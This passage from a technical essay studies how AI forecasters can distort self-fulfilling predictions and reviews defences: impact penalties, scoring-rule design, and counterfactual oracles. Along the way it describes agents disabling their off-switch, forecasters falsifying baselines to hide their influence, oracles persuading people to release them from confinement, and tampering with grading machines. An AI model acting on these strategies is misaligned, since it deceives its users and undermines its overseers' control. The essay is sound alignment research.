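*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. The baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing at the current step, given everything it has done so far. The agent is penalised once for each effect and gains nothing by reversing it later. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent kept the vase safe under every penalty that used this baseline. For forecasts, the penalty would compare publishing today's bulletin with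 skipping it, given all the earlier ones.

This baseline needs a way to count delayed effects. When a warning appears, nobody has left town yet, and by the next day the baseline already includes the departures. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate both branches into the future, with the agent doing nothing further in either, and compare the results.

Some offsetting is desirable, though. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. A forecaster's retraction is like closing the door. Suppose yesterday's warning of a bank run was a mistake and depositors are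 panicking. A correction today would have a large effect compared with silence, so the stepwise penalty discourages it. The plain inaction baseline would encourage it, because the correction brings the world closer to what would have happened without any forecasts.

A comment in the Alignment Forum discussion *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* describes a related trade-off. The stepwise baseline probably avoids offsetting but leaves an incentive to manipulate people, while the plain inaction baseline can do the reverse. The comment also points out that a penalty that excludes human reactions gives an agent a reason to work through humans. A forecaster affects the world mainly through its readers, so such a penalty would miss nearly all of the forecaster's influence.

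Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A daily flood bulletin has a similar problem, because a town whose forecaster goes silent is a different baseline from a town that never had one. If the bulletin failed to appear one day, residents might take the silence for an all-clear, or for a sign that the forecasting office had flooded.

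### Measuring the difference

A natural measure of deviation is whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. In a gridworld with a box in the way, this measure failed under every baseline. The agent could push the box sideways, or take a shorter route by pushing it into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck. Neither push could be undone exactly, so both incurred the maximum penalty and the agent chose the shorter route.

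Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability counts how much else the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all N states x. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is at x, smaller if x takes many steps to reach, and 0 if the agent can never reach it. A box in the corner makes many more states unreachable than a box moved to the side, and agents with this penalty moved it to the side.

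Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, and Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

The agent's reward is its task reward minus λ times this sum divided by a scale factor, such as the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅). Random auxiliary goals worked, and as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues attribute this to overlap between goals. An agent that breaks expensive equipment, for example, makes many different goals harder to achieve.

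They compared several versions in five gridworlds, where the agent had to avoid cornering a box, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and stopping a pallet that was on its way to a person.

| Penalty | Baseline | What it failed to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Nothing |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | Putting the vase back |
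| Attainable utility | Starting state | Disabling the off-switch, stopping the pallet |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Stepwise inaction | Disabling the off-switch |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Disabling the off-switch, putting the vase back |

The fourth row shows why the successful version penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes more able to pursue its goals, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage that.

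A version of relative reachability that ignores how long it takes to reach a state penalises only irreversible changes. This penalty could discourage a forecaster from causing a bank run without discouraging flood warnings, because people can return to an evacuated town, whereas a failed bank may never reopen. But R measures what the agent itself can bring about, and a forecaster brings things about by influencing its readers. Taken literally, the measure would track the forecaster's power over its audience rather than the depositors' losses. It would also be very hard to compute, since Krakovna and colleagues calculated reachability between every pair of states, which they say is not feasible for anything more complex than a gridworld.

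### A flood warning

A small calculation, made up for illustration and not taken from the literature, shows the central difficulty. A flood is 90% likely whatever anyone says. The share of residents who evacuate equals the probability r that the forecaster reports, and without a forecast nobody leaves. The forecaster receives the quadratic score minus 0.8 times the share who evacuate, so the expected reward is

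0.82 − 2(r − 0.9)² − 0.8r.

Setting the slope to zero gives −4(r − 0.9) − 0.8 = 0, so the best report is

r = 0.9 − 0.8/4 = 70%.

An honest report of 90% has an expected reward of 0.10, while a report of 70% has an expected reward of 0.18, so the penalty leads the forecaster to understate the risk. Without the penalty, it would have reported 90%, because its forecast cannot affect the flood. In a town of 10,000 people, 2,000 who would have left after the honest warning now stay in the path of the water.

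In general, the forecaster's best report is below the true probability by a quarter of the weight on evacuations, with a minimum of zero. Residents who worked this out could add 20 points to every forecast. A published 70% would then lead 90% of them to evacuate, and the forecaster would still have no reason to report anything else. But the penalty would no longer reduce the forecast's influence. Residents also couldn't recover smaller risks by adding 20 points, because the forecaster reports 0% for every flood with a chance of 20% or less.

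The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose 80% of residents would leave if they heard nothing, while a published forecast of r still makes a share r of residents leave. If the baseline is inaction, the penalty is 0.8 times the gap between r and 80%, and the best report is exactly 80%. The forecaster would give the same report for any true chance between 60% and 100%, which hides differences that residents might badly want to know about. If the baseline is the starting state, the best report is again 70%, and the forecast causes a tenth of the town to stay home who would have left without it.

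### Who forecasts the baseline?

An experimenter can run a gridworld twice, once with the agent and once without it. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing. When a forecast is about a real town or bank, someone has to estimate what would have happened if nobody had published it. That estimate is itself a forecast about a world that nobody will observe.

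If the forecaster supplies the estimate, it can hide its influence. In the bank example, it could announce that a run is certain and claim that the chance of a run would have been 94.6% even without the announcement, which would make its measured influence zero. Armstrong and Levinstein raise a similar concern about their own proposal, in which the AI calculates R with its own probability estimates and might alter the part of itself that produces them.

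The alternative is to use a second forecaster, but its mistakes then distort the public forecast. In the flood example, suppose nobody would leave if there were no forecast, but the second forecaster believes 80% would. The best report is then 80% instead of 70%, so the penalty happens to do less damage. In the bank example, the same kind of mistake makes the penalty do more damage. Suppose the penalty is 0.06 times the change in the chance of a run, and the second forecaster wrongly puts the chance of a run without any forecast at 90%. The penalty then falls mainly on reassuring forecasts, and the advantage of forecasting a run with certainty over the best reassuring forecast roughly doubles, from 0.048 to 0.094.

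The second forecaster also needs an incentive to be right. Scoring it against real outcomes doesn't provide one, because those outcomes occur after the public forecast has appeared. The designer could sometimes hide the forecast and observe the baseline directly, as discussed in a later section. Otherwise the designer needs another reason to trust the second forecaster and, as with a trusted auditor, could often have asked it for the public forecast instead. This objection is weaker when the baseline is easy to estimate. Records of past floods that struck without warning might show roughly how many people leave unprompted, and using them takes less skill than forecasting a flood.

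Chance further complicates the comparison. The appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) considers an agent standing idle in a room that a person has a 10% chance of entering. It argues for comparing the agent's effects with what would have happened in that specific case, whether or not the person was going to walk in, rather than with an average over both possibilities. Lindner and colleagues would instead compare probabilities, because in a chaotic world any single imagined history differs from the real one in many ways that don't matter.

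Suppose there is a 10% chance that the mayor will order everyone out whatever the forecast. A designer who compared one actual outcome with an average baseline could end up blaming the forecaster for the mayor's order. Both proposals avoid this. The specific comparison requires knowing whether the mayor would have given the order that day. The other requires only the probability, which makes it more practical for forecasts, but someone still has to estimate that probability without the forecaster's influence. A forecaster's readers are also agents, and *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* lists the presence of other agents among the things that can weaken or break the future-task method's safety guarantees.

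### Lighter penalties

Defenders can reply that a weight of 0.8 was far too large. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This works well in the bank example. If the chance of a run would be 10% without a forecast, a weight of 0.06 on changes to that chance is enough to make a reassuring forecast score best. The same weight on evacuations would lower the flood warning by only 1.5 percentage points, to 88.5%.

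Other cases need a much larger penalty weight. Suppose drivers fill their tanks in proportion to the published probability of a petrol shortage, so that whatever probability is published becomes the true one. Without a forecast, the chance would be 50%. Forecasting a certain shortage has an expected score of 1, against 0.5 for forecasting 50%, and shifts the probability by 50 percentage points, so the penalty deters it only if the weight is above 1. In the evacuation case, a weight of 1 would lower the flood warning by 25 percentage points.

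This example also has no safe middle range. Just above a weight of 1, the forecaster reports 50% and has no influence, but just below it, the best report jumps to 0% or 100%. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a designer might lower μ through a million steps at which the AI does nothing, and that the very next step might lead to dangerous behaviour. Lindner and colleagues make the same objection to tuning in fixed steps.

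Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the system is running. They adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious baseline action. After each action, the weight changes by

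η(loss − α),

where α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate and η is the step size. A harmful action raises the weight and a harmless one lowers it. In a text adventure game, the agent committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5% without the penalty and 12.7% with a target of 15%, and its game reward was about the same. A target of 5% produced 6.2% and cut the reward from 54.0 to 39.5.

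The method addresses the choice of weight, but it assumes that the baseline action is harmless and that someone can observe the harm after each action. When a bank fails, an observer can't tell how much of the harm the forecast caused. Overman and Bayati also note that controlling a long-run average is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. If the first evidence that the weight is too low is the collapse of a large bank, raising the weight afterwards won't undo the damage.

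### Penalising only chosen effects

The better reply is to narrow what the penalty covers, as recent work on side effects has often done. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to change particular features of their environment and penalises changes to the others, measured from the starting state and weighted separately for each feature. *RLVP* (2026) rewards language-model agents for the outcome and penalises harmful steps that a program can verify. On one benchmark, the penalty cut a small model's harmful actions roughly sixfold, although the model rarely solved the benchmark either way (about 10% of the time with the penalty and 12% without).

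*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a list of permitted changes as a test rather than a training penalty. It gave 11 leading language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user had authorised. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Requiring three models to ask for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52–71% but lowered the share of goals achieved by 13–17 percentage points.

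These results show that explicit restrictions can be useful, but they don't solve the problems with a general measure of impact. An agent's action log records an email sent to the wrong customer, but a forecaster's log would record only the authorised publication of a number, not the withdrawals that followed.

For forecasts, the obvious variable to choose is the probability of the event itself. A single score depends only on the report and that event, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing anything else. (A later section covers another option, penalising changes to the readers' preferences.) In the flood example, the forecast can't change the chance of a flood, so the penalty is zero and the best report is 90%. Under the quadratic rule, a penalty weight of 2 always removes the gain from making the event more predictable, because the score for an honest report never rises by more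 than 0.02 for each percentage point of change in the true probability.

Someone still has to estimate the baseline, and the restriction also fails when a warning helps to prevent what it warns of. Suppose residents respond to the forecast by piling up sandbags, so that the chance of a flood is 0.9 − 0.4r, where r is the reported chance. The accurate forecast is about 64%. Without a penalty, the highest-scoring report is about 61% and the real chance is 66%. A penalty of 2 times the change from the original 90% makes the forecast less accurate and the flood more likely, lowering the highest-scoring report to 50% and raising the real chance to 70%.

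Lindner and colleagues describe the same fault in a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the mass of waste it releases. The penalty may favour a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless waste, and changing the penalty's weight doesn't fix this. The penalty has to distinguish good effects from bad ones. This is easy for floods, because the designer can penalise only increases in their probability. But for a forecaster asked about elections, mergers and wars, the designer would again need a list of bad outcomes, which a general penalty on influence was meant to avoid.

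## Choosing a scoring rule that makes distortion unprofitable

A scoring rule requires only the report and the outcome, whereas a penalty on misreporting requires an estimate of the truth and a penalty on influence requires an estimate of what would have happened without the forecast. The quadratic and logarithmic rules are two of infinitely many strictly proper scoring rules, so a designer might hope to find another under which distortion doesn't raise the forecaster's expected score, and so avoid needing a separate penalty.

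Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, for events with two outcomes, some rules make the highest-scoring forecast as accurate as the designer likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts influence events. But the payments under those rules are so lopsided that few people could use them. They also showed that with three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee an error below a certain level.

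### The forecaster's stake in the outcome

Every strictly proper rule fits a formula due to Gneiting and Raftery:

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)·(q − p).

For two outcomes, this is the formula given earlier, except that g replaces G′, the slope of the honest score G; p is still the published forecast. For more outcomes, p, q and g(p) are lists with one entry per outcome, and the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

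With two outcomes, g(p) is the forecaster's stake in the event, meaning how much more they earn if it happens than if it doesn't. This follows from subtracting the formula's value at q = 0 from its value at q = 1. Under the quadratic rule, g(p) = 4p − 2, so a forecaster who publishes 75% earns one point more if the event happens, while one who publishes 50% earns the same either way.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier version of the paper that covers only two outcomes, compares this to a betting market. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a candidate wins, and a trader who thinks the candidate has a 60% chance buys every contract on offer for up to 60 cents. The trader now holds many contracts and so wants the candidate to win. If paying 62 cents for one more contract raises the candidate's chance to 61%, the trader expects to lose a cent on that contract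 but to gain on all the others.

The influence slope f′(p) is the number of percentage points by which the true probability moves when the published forecast moves by one. At a score-maximising forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, a tiny change in the report cannot raise the expected score, so

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p) = 0.

Rearranging this gives the size of the distortion:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p).

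The error is the influence slope times the stake, g(p), divided by g′(p), the curvature of G, which determines how much an inaccurate report lowers the expected score. Under the quadratic rule, g(p)/g′(p) is p − 0.5. In the coin example, the influence slope is 0.2 and the best report is about 83%, so the error is 0.2 times 33 percentage points, or a little under 7 points.

### Why the honest forecast almost never scores best

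As shown earlier, a self-consistent forecast strictly between 0% and 100% can score best only in special cases. In the last formula, these are the cases where the influence slope or the stake is zero. Because g always rises with p, the stake is zero for at most one forecast.

Both cases are coincidences, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove a theorem to that effect. They draw a smooth influence function at random from a distribution that gives no single combination of value and slope a positive probability. Then, with probability 1, no forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is both self-consistent and score-maximising. The assumption excludes events such as rain, where the influence slope is zero everywhere. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the error, which could be as small as a hundredth of a percentage point.

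Another of their results is that, for every strictly proper rule and every probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, there is an influence function for which p* is the only self-consistent forecast but some other forecast scores better. The construction starts with a world in which every forecast makes itself true. Because G is strictly convex, some other forecast then scores better than p*. The influence is then weakened very slightly, so that every resulting probability is pulled a little towards p*. This makes p* the only self-consistent forecast but hardly changes the scores, so the other forecast still scores better.

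For example, suppose f(p) = 0.85p + 0.09, which makes 60% the only self-consistent forecast. Under the quadratic rule, that forecast has an expected score of 0.52, while a forecast of 100% makes the event 94% likely and has an expected score of 0.88. A designer therefore can't make a forecaster safe just by checking that the only self-consistent forecast is harmless, as *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* notes.

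### Limits on the error

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the error for any number of outcomes:

error ≤ (influence slope × size of g) / curvature of G.

Error means the straight-line distance between the published probabilities and the true ones. With several outcomes, the influence slope is the largest factor by which f can multiply the size of a change in the forecast, and the curvature is the smallest curvature in any direction. The proof uses a small step from the published forecast towards the truth. If the published forecast is score-maximising, that step cannot raise the expected score, so any score gained through accuracy is no more than the score lost through influence. The argument also holds for forecasts of 0% and 100%, where the exact formula may fail.

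In the two-outcome case, if the influence slope is never more than L, the error in the published probability is at most 0.5L under the quadratic rule and about 0.22L under the logarithmic rule. When L is below 1, there is only one self-consistent forecast, and dividing these limits by 1 − L bounds how far the published forecast can be from it. When L is close to 1, this distance can be much larger than the error. In the example with a slope of 0.85, a forecast of certainty is wrong by only 6 points but is 40 points from the self-consistent forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that as the slope approaches 1, the distance can get arbitrarily close to 100 points under any strictly proper rule.

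The smaller limit for the logarithmic rule is less reassuring for rare events. If the influence slope is 0.25 and the self-consistent forecast puts the risk of a dam failing at 2.5%, the best report under the logarithmic rule is a risk of 1%, which makes the true risk 2.1%. The error is only about one percentage point, but the reported risk is less than half the true risk. The quadratic rule does worse, since its best report is a risk of zero when the true risk is 1.9%.

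### Why extra curvature doesn't help

The limit has curvature in its denominator, so the obvious way to shrink it is to increase the curvature. Researchers who study performative prediction in general do this with the regularisation described earlier. Their aim is to bring the loss-minimising prediction closer to a stable one, which is the counterpart of a self-consistent forecast.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss-minimising model as usually more desirable than the stable one, because it achieves the lowest loss in the world it creates. It is also harder to find. Checking that a model is stable requires looking only at the world that model produces, while checking that it minimises the loss requires comparing it with every other model, each in the world it would produce. But when the predictions are forecasts, a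 low loss may mean only that the forecaster has made events easier to predict, so the designer has less reason to want the lowest loss.

Regularisation also makes a scoring rule improper, as noted earlier, and a little algebra shows why. If the designer adds a regularising term R(p) to the reward, a forecaster with no influence and a belief q has the highest expected reward where

g′(p)(q − p) + R′(p) = 0, so p = q + R′(p)/g′(p).

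The forecaster reports every q honestly only if R′ is zero everywhere, which makes R a constant and therefore useless. Any non-constant R introduces errors into forecasts that have no influence in order to reduce errors in influential ones.

The designer could instead add curvature by choosing a different G, which keeps the rule proper. But g is the slope of G, so if G's curvature is at least c everywhere, g rises by at least c between 0% and 100%, and the stake must reach at least c/2 somewhere. The ratio of the largest stake to the smallest curvature is therefore at least one half, and the quadratic rule already achieves that minimum.

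### Exponential rules

The error at a given forecast depends only on the stake and the curvature at that forecast, so a rule can do better by having both grow together. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, which for two outcomes sets

g(p) = e^(Kp) and G(p) = e^(Kp)/K,

where K is a positive number that the designer chooses. The slope of an exponential curve is proportional to its height, so g(p)/g′(p) is 1/K at every forecast. The error of a score-maximising forecast is then at most L/K, and setting K = L/ε keeps it within any tolerance ε. (The proof in the paper sets K at half the value it needs, but the theorem is correct.) When L is below 1, dividing that K by 1 − L also keeps the forecast within ε of the self-consistent one.

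The table below compares the rules on the coin, whose only self-consistent forecast is 75%. The last column gives the penalty for a small error when the true chance is 75%, divided by the penalty for the same error when the true chance is 50%.

| Rule | Best report | Actual chance | Error in points | Relative cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 83.3% | 76.7% | 6.7 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 80.6% | 76.1% | 4.5 | 1.3 |
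| Exponential, K = 20 | 76.3% | 75.3% | 1.0 | about 150 |
| Exponential, K = 200 | 75.1% | 75.0% | 0.1 | about 5 × 10²¹ |

The distortion almost disappears, but the last column shows how unevenly these rules penalise errors. Suppose the influence slope could be as high as 1 and the designer will accept an error of one percentage point, so K is 100. An error that costs a human forecaster one cent when the true chance is 50% would then cost about $170,000 when the true chance is two thirds. An AI system trained on such a rule would learn mostly from events with high probabilities, and might be much worse at telling 45% from 55%. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* calls these rules "relatively outlandish" and warns that they may also cause numerical problems in training.

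Another formula would not avoid the problem. To keep the error within ε, the stake can be at most ε/L times the curvature, so wherever the stake is positive it must grow at least exponentially, at a rate of L/ε. With a slope of 1 and a tolerance of one point, the stake multiplies by about 2.7 with every percentage point. This argument is informal because it assumes that any forecast could be the best one for some influence function. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version without that assumption, using influence functions in which a higher forecast makes the event less likely. They show that the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties for a fixed misreport must grow exponentially with 1/ε.

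The proved minimum difference in penalties is much smaller than the difference under the exponential rule, at least for moderate tolerances. With a slope of up to 1 and a tolerance of one point, the penalties must differ by a factor of at least 7 between true chances of 25% and 75%. Under the exponential rule, they differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. At a tolerance of a tenth of a point, the proved minimum rises to about 5 × 10²⁰.

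Part of the gap is easy to close. A symmetrical rule, which is not in the paper, sets

g(p) = e^(K(p − 0.5)) − e^(−K(p − 0.5)).

The stake is now zero at 50% and grows in both directions, so it compounds over only half the range. The accuracy guarantee is the same, and the factor falls from 5 × 10²¹ to roughly 10¹¹. That is still far too large for paying people, but the proved minimum is only 7, so the theorem leaves open whether a usable rule exists for errors of around a point.

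### Three outcomes

With two outcomes, a forecaster can misreport only by giving a probability that is too high or too low, and the forecaster's stake lies in one of the same two directions. With a third outcome, the forecaster can misreport the probability of one outcome to influence another.

Suppose candidates A, B and C are running in an election. B and C are equally strong, but a published gap between their chances makes their parties quarrel, which helps A. A's chance is 50% plus 0.2 points for every point of published gap, and B and C share the rest equally. Under the quadratic rule, the report with the highest expected score gives A 52%, B 30% and C 18%, while the true chances after that report are 52%, 24% and 24%. The forecast for A is exactly right, but the forecaster misreports B and C because the gap makes A more likely to win and the result easier to predict.

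A designer could prevent this particular distortion by penalising errors in the gap between B and C more heavily, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can prevent all distortions of this kind. Each possible forecast can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with G as the height of a bowl above it. Contour lines join forecasts that have the same expected score when honest. Since g points straight uphill, small moves along a contour barely change the forecaster's expected score. They construct an influence function in which a misreport along the contour pushes the true probabilities uphill. If the contour is nearly straight over that distance, the forecaster loses less from the misreport than it gains from the change in probabilities.

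A rule could prevent this only if its contours bent sharply everywhere. But some contour encloses a circle in the middle of the triangle and touches it. Where they touch, the contour can't bend more sharply than the circle, so every rule has a vulnerable stretch.

The resulting lower bound on the error is small. When influence is weak, the proof rules out guarantees better than about 0.013 times the influence slope, whereas the quadratic rule guarantees an error of at most about 0.82 times the slope. For a slope of 0.1, the best achievable guarantee is between about 0.001 and 0.08. The theorem shows that perfection is impossible, but a three-outcome rule could still be good enough for most purposes.

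The theorem still applies if the election is split into three yes-or-no questions, each scored with an exponential rule. If one forecaster answers all three and receives the total, that total is a proper scoring rule for the three-way forecast, so the floor applies to it too.

### How large are the errors in simulations?

Oesterheld and colleagues also computed score-maximising forecasts for many simple influence functions. In the two-outcome case they used straight lines,

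f(p) = p* + α(p − p*),

with a self-consistent forecast p* and an influence slope α between 0 and 1. For each slope they looked for the p* that produced the largest error. Under both the quadratic and the logarithmic rule, the largest error matched the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. With a slope of 0.25, for instance, the quadratic rule can lead to a forecast of 100% for an event whose true chance is 87.5%.

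Above a slope of 0.5, the largest error falls, because forecasts cannot exceed 100% and because strong influence makes almost any forecast come true. At a slope of 0.9, the largest error under the quadratic rule is only 5 points. But the forecaster may then forecast 100% for an event that would have had just over a 50% chance after an honest forecast. A user who checked only how often forecasts came true would rate this forecaster highly.

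For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random influence functions and again used the quadratic rule. Each function mixed five randomly drawn probability distributions, weighted by the published forecast. They stopped 52 runs that had not finished after 120 seconds, leaving 948.

| Distance from the best report | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the true probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
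| To the self-consistent forecast | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These errors are straight-line distances, so a forecast that puts one outcome about 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low has an error of 0.1. The typical error was therefore large enough to matter to someone acting on the forecast. The theoretical limit was much higher, exceeding the actual error by an average of 0.404.

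The error correlated more strongly with how extreme the self-consistent forecast was (0.41) than with the strength of influence (0.31). This fits the formula for the quadratic rule, in which the stake grows as the forecast moves away from equal probabilities. A sharper version of the limit therefore multiplies the influence slope by the distance between the published forecast and equal probabilities. On average, it exceeded the actual error by 0.064. Readers can calculate it only after seeing the forecast, but it could be useful as a warning. For example, if the influence slope is at most 0.2, a published 90% chance under the quadratic rule is off by at most 8 percentage points.

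The simulations show that a forecaster can gain from a sizeable distortion without unusual or finely tuned conditions. They can't show how common such distortions would be in practice, because the results depend on how the influence functions were drawn. The regression line in the paper implies that the five-outcome functions had an average slope of about 0.56, which is more influence than most published forecasts are likely to have. Straight-line functions with a slope below 1 have only one self-consistent forecast, so they leave out bank runs. They also leave out thresholds at which an authority suddenly steps in. Every run assumes that the forecaster knows f and maximises its expected score, taking its own influence into account. Some training methods discussed later do not produce such a forecaster.

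### Accurate forecasts that still favour an outcome

Even under a rule that guarantees near-perfect accuracy, the forecaster prefers some self-consistent forecasts to others. As in the bank example, a self-consistent forecast that lies between two others never scores best. With more than two outcomes, the same is true of one that is a mixture of several others.

A reader commenting on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* asked whether a rule could make G flat, so that no honest forecast scored better than another, and guessed that this might require scoring forecasts in batches. Boeken and colleagues' repeated-outcome penalty, described earlier, does this by subtracting an estimate of how unpredictable the event was. The estimate must be corrected for chance variation. Otherwise, the average penalty for n outcomes contains an extra q(1 − q)/n, where q is the true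 probability after publication, so predictable events again score better. In simulations with small samples, they found this kind of bias in the uncorrected estimate but not in the corrected one. They also give a version for numerical outcomes such as prices, in which the correction is half the average gap between pairs of observed values.

For a single event, the designer cannot remove the preference but can choose its direction. An exponential rule with K = 100 leads the forecaster in the bank example to publish about 92%, and the bank very probably fails. The mirror-image rule, in which the stake grows as the forecast falls, leads to a forecast of about 9%, and the bank very probably survives. Both forecasts are accurate to within a percentage point. The mirror-image rule works here because everyone would rather the bank survived. For an election between two candidates, the designer would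 have to decide which one the forecaster should favour.

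## Scoring only the forecasts that nobody has read

A forecaster's stake in the outcome does harm only if the forecast can affect that outcome. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) therefore keep an ordinary proper scoring rule but apply it only to forecasts that nobody has seen. They call a forecaster rewarded this way a counterfactual oracle.

Scoring only unread forecasts was designed for a more dangerous system than a newspaper's bank forecaster. The proposal assumes an arbitrarily intelligent AI that can affect the world only through its answers, and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it from confinement. If release brings the highest reward, the system will give that answer. The remedy also works for the less dangerous problem of a forecast that scores well because it makes itself come true.

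### Hiding the forecast

Someone asks a question that an automatic system will be able to settle later, such as whether a bank will suffer a run this month. The forecaster reports a probability, and a random draw then determines whether anyone will see it. Usually people will see it, in which case the forecaster gets a reward of zero and its session ends before anyone reads the forecast. Occasionally the forecast is hidden, and the forecaster receives its score once the automatic system has settled the question.

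Let ε be the chance of hiding, and q₀ the probability of the event when nobody sees the forecast. The expected reward for reporting p is

ε × S(p, q₀) + (1 − ε) × 0 = εS(p, q₀).

Without hiding, the expected score would be S(p, f(p)), and the forecaster could raise it by choosing p to move f(p). But q₀ doesn't depend on p, because a forecast is scored only when nobody has read it. The factor ε shrinks all rewards equally, so it doesn't change which report is best, and under any strictly proper scoring rule that report is q₀.

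Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of a run if nobody sees a forecast. Forecasting a certain run had an expected score of 0.892 when the designer scored published forecasts. When the designer scores only forecasts that nobody has read, it averages −0.80, while an honest forecast of 10% averages 0.82. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the system as alternating between a mode in which people read its answer and a mode in which it can earn a reward. The system never has both the ability and the incentive to influence the world at the same time.

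Chan's audit penalty was also meant to make the forecaster report q₀. Hiding forecasts does this without an auditor, because the hidden forecasts are scored against real outcomes. It also helps with the baseline problem for influence penalties, since the hidden cases show what happens when people see no forecast.

The device has to hide forecasts randomly and unpredictably. If the designers hid forecasts only in quiet weeks, q₀ would describe only quiet weeks. A forecast that people read earns zero whatever its content, so the forecaster's only incentive to be honest is the chance that the device will hide the forecast.

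The outcome must also be independent of the hidden report. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, states this as the condition that nothing about the prediction leaks out. Commenters on Michaël Trazzi's *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* objected that the grading machine is part of the world, so a sufficiently capable system might tamper with it. Wei Dai, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, recommends keeping the forecast in a protected store, recording the outcome independently and then computing a simple distance between the two, which leaves much less to attack. But Wei Dai accepted in the comments that a system able to break out of its confinement could still gain by changing the recorded outcome. Hiding the forecast removes the reward for persuading readers, but preventing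 tampering still depends on computer security.

### Learning from one question in a hundred

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the predictions, the companies' profits were 25, 24 and so on down to 0. A published prediction was partly self-fulfilling, because the company then earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network learned only from predictions that nobody saw, and its error on those fell to zero.

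The network's published predictions were inaccurate. A company that would have earned 6 without a published prediction earned 7.8 after the network predicted 6. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. For a perfectly trained network, the average squared error on published predictions would be about 19, or a typical miss of more than 4 units of profit. The experiment shows what the design is meant to predict, but not whether it would restrain a system capable of planning, since this network was far too simple to plan.

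The main practical drawback is slow learning. If 1% of forecasts are hidden, 10,000 questions yield only about 100 scored forecasts. If every event had a 50% chance, the observed frequency would typically differ from 50% by 5 percentage points with 100 outcomes, compared with half a point with 10,000.

Withholding a larger share of forecasts speeds up learning but deprives more people of forecasts they need. In the earlier evacuation example, hiding an honest warning would leave 9,000 more people in the path of a probable flood. The designers could exempt flood warnings from withholding, but those warnings would then never be scored, and a forecaster that could detect the exemption would have no incentive to make them honest.

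Someone also has to settle the question when the forecast is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors still test the treatment when the device hides the forecast.

Participants in the discussion of Trazzi's post pointed out that giving published forecasts a reward of zero can mislead a system that learns by trial and error. Scores under the logarithmic rule are never above zero, so a published forecast gets the same reward as a perfect one. If each forecast has a 1% chance of being hidden, a report that the system has tried 100 times has a 37% chance of never having been hidden, in which case even a terrible report would have a perfect record. The zeros even out in the long run, but the system could learn the wrong lesson early on. One participant suggested not updating the system after a published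 forecast, and Trazzi's side of the discussion agreed that this would work.

Another suggestion was to train the system on past data first and use hidden forecasts to keep it up to date. Wei Dai, drawing on an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, explains that the hidden cases can't differ systematically from those in which people use the forecasts, because the device picks them at random after the system has answered. A fixed set of historical data might differ systematically from the cases in which people use the forecasts.

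*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that hides forecasts only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. Nobody then has to withhold real forecasts, but the forecasts depend on how well the system models a world in which nobody reads them.

### A short list of permitted answers

The same paper by Armstrong and O'Rourke proposes a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle. People always read its answer, but it must choose from a short list that its designers believe to be safe. The list might contain n companies, with the implied question of which company's shares will do best over the next week. The reward is then

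(n − rank)/(n − 1),

so naming the best performer earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0.

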